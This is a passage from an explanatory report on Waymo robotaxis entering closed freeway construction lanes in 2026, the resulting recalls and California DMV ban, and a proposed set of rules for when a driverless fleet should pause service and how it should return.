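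On 18 May seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. The committee restricted freeway driving again on 19 May, and on 8 June Waymo decided to recall 3,871 vehicles. The new software was meant to recognise roadworks better, give them priority over other freeway hazards and slow the car if it might already be inside them. Waymo also gave remote assistants more ways to help a car that had entered roadworks.

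Waymo started updating cars on 16 June and resumed some freeway driving on 25 June. Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (2026) dates the return of public rides to 29 July, starting in Phoenix. In a statement quoted by Gizmodo, Waymo said the return would include areas with construction.

The problem recurred in the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) counts eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that Waymo updated its software on 6 November so that its cars would encounter fewer closed lanes. Three days later, three cars entered lanes closed off with cones.

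California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) cites three cars that entered a closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, almost certainly the same three. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* dates the event to 5 November, which would put it before the update. The recall filing's date is more likely, because KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026), published on 17 November, places the event in the previous week.

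The DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways from 11 November, calling its driverless operation there "an imminent hazard to public safety". The agency also cited the car that tried to pass a highway patrol traffic break on Interstate 280. The order became public on 17 November, and Waymo also suspended freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, its other freeway markets. City-street service continued.

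KQED describes the order as covering testing too, but Waymo said it would keep testing on highways with a specialist in the car (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Before the DMV lifts the order, Waymo must show that its cars can handle construction zones, emergency scenes and other complex conditions. The DMV has given no timetable.

Waymo filed a second freeway recall on 19 November, covering 4,488 vehicles. By 30 November, its only remedy was still to keep them off freeways. Also on 19 November, it filed a recall for intersections where people direct traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that this recall followed a collision. A Waymo had obeyed an officer, who was then briefly hidden from view. Waymo had finished the update for this recall on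 6 November.

#### Counting closures instead of weeks

The school-bus calculation doesn't transfer directly to freeways, because several cars can enter the same badly marked closure. The 13 entries in April and May happened on only three days out of 38. Counting days rather than entries gives a rate of 0.55 a week, so the test would require about five and a half weeks without an entry. The entries in the second filing begin in October, about nine weeks after public rides returned, so Waymo may have passed such a test before the problem came back. However, service was returning gradually, and the cars may have met few closures at first.

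Counting closures avoids this difficulty. To be 95% confident that a car wrongly enters no more than one closure in 1,000, Waymo would need its cars to pass 3,000 varied closures without wrongly entering any. Twenty test cars that each pass five closures a night would take 30 nights. A specialist at the wheel can stop a car that heads for the cones, and engineers should count each such stop as a failure.

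### What a pause costs

If robotaxis crash less often than people do, taking them off the road may cause injuries. Figures from Waymo's data hub allow a rough estimate. Suppose the whole fleet stops for a week in which it would have driven four million miles, half of them with passengers. At about 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, the pause prevents 2.7 crashes. If every passenger drives the same route instead, at the human rate of 3.8 per million miles, those two million miles produce 7.6 crashes. The result is a net increase of about five injury crashes.

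The result depends heavily on what passengers do instead. If they all take ride-hailing cars that are empty for 40% of their miles, the pause causes about ten. If half of them walk, take a train or stay at home, it causes about one. Under the middle assumption, a new fault would have to nearly triple Waymo's injury crash rate before stopping all its cars reduced injuries.

Narrower pauses cause far fewer extra injury crashes. Suppose Waymo drove 30,000 miles a week in Austin during school pick-up and drop-off times, half of them with passengers. By the same method, with Austin's crash rates, the pause the district wanted would have caused one extra injury crash about every 31 school weeks and prevented about 40 violations in that time.

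Whether that is a good exchange depends on how often an illegal pass hits a child. Surveys of American bus drivers imply that people pass stopped school buses illegally tens of millions of times a year, and very few of those passes injure anyone. If we count only injuries, Waymo's refusal is defensible, but a child hit by a car can die, while most of the extra crashes would be minor. Waymo also refused because it believed its fix had worked, which it had not yet shown. It could have chosen a less disruptive restriction by making every car remain stopped while a stop arm was out, whatever else the software calculated, and routing cars away from known bus stops at those times.

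The case for pausing is stronger on freeways, where human drivers crash less per mile and Waymo's advantage is unproven. Suppose a pause shifts 10,000 trips a week, each 12 miles long, to human drivers, and they have one injury crash per million freeway miles. Even if Waymo's cars never crashed, the pause would cause only about one injury crash every eight weeks. In less than six weeks of October and November, 11 Waymo cars entered closed freeway lanes, where people may be working on foot.

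### Rules for stopping and returning

If a company knows where the danger is, it should restrict the smallest part of its service that contains it. Otherwise, it has to start with a wide restriction and narrow it as engineers learn more.

| Scope | When to restrict | Example | What must happen before return |
|---|---|---|---|
| One road type or manoeuvre | Two separate events with the same failure, or one with people in the car's path | Freeways, after entries into closed lanes | Engineers find the cause, replay every recorded event and meet the target number of closures |
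| One city | A local condition the cars cannot handle, or local crews who cannot cope with stopped cars | Waymo's pause in Atlanta after flash floods | The condition ends, or the fix passes tests in that city |
| Whole fleet | A fault any car may have that affects braking, steering or the detection of people | A bad release that has reached every car | Staff restore the old release or check the faulty part in each car |

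The company should write these triggers down before launch, because each event looks like an exception when it happens. According to Potter, Waymo called its freeway episodes "largely isolated incidents". Its committee restricted freeway driving within a day of the May entries. In the school-bus case, Waymo imposed no restrictions and decided to send out a correction 38 days after the first known event.

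Someone who isn't responsible for the growth of the service should decide when a restriction ends. The DMV's order meets this condition because Waymo can't lift it. But the DMV still depends largely on Waymo's data, so it should ask how many closures the cars encountered as well as how many they entered.

A restricted fleet should return to service in stages, starting with replays of recorded events in simulation, then moving to a track, to public roads with specialists aboard, and to driverless cars in one city. Waymo followed part of this order in the summer by reopening public rides in Phoenix first, but it seems to have lacked a strict enough rule for going back to an earlier stage. After eight closed-lane incidents in five weeks, it updated its software on 6 November while freeway rides continued.

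A rule that restored the restriction after any entry into a coned-off lane would have stopped freeway rides in October or early November, before the three cars entered on 9 November. Such a rule will sometimes stop freeway rides because a crew forgot to collect its cones. Staff can usually confirm this within a day by checking the car's video with the road authority, and the cars can use city streets in the meantime.
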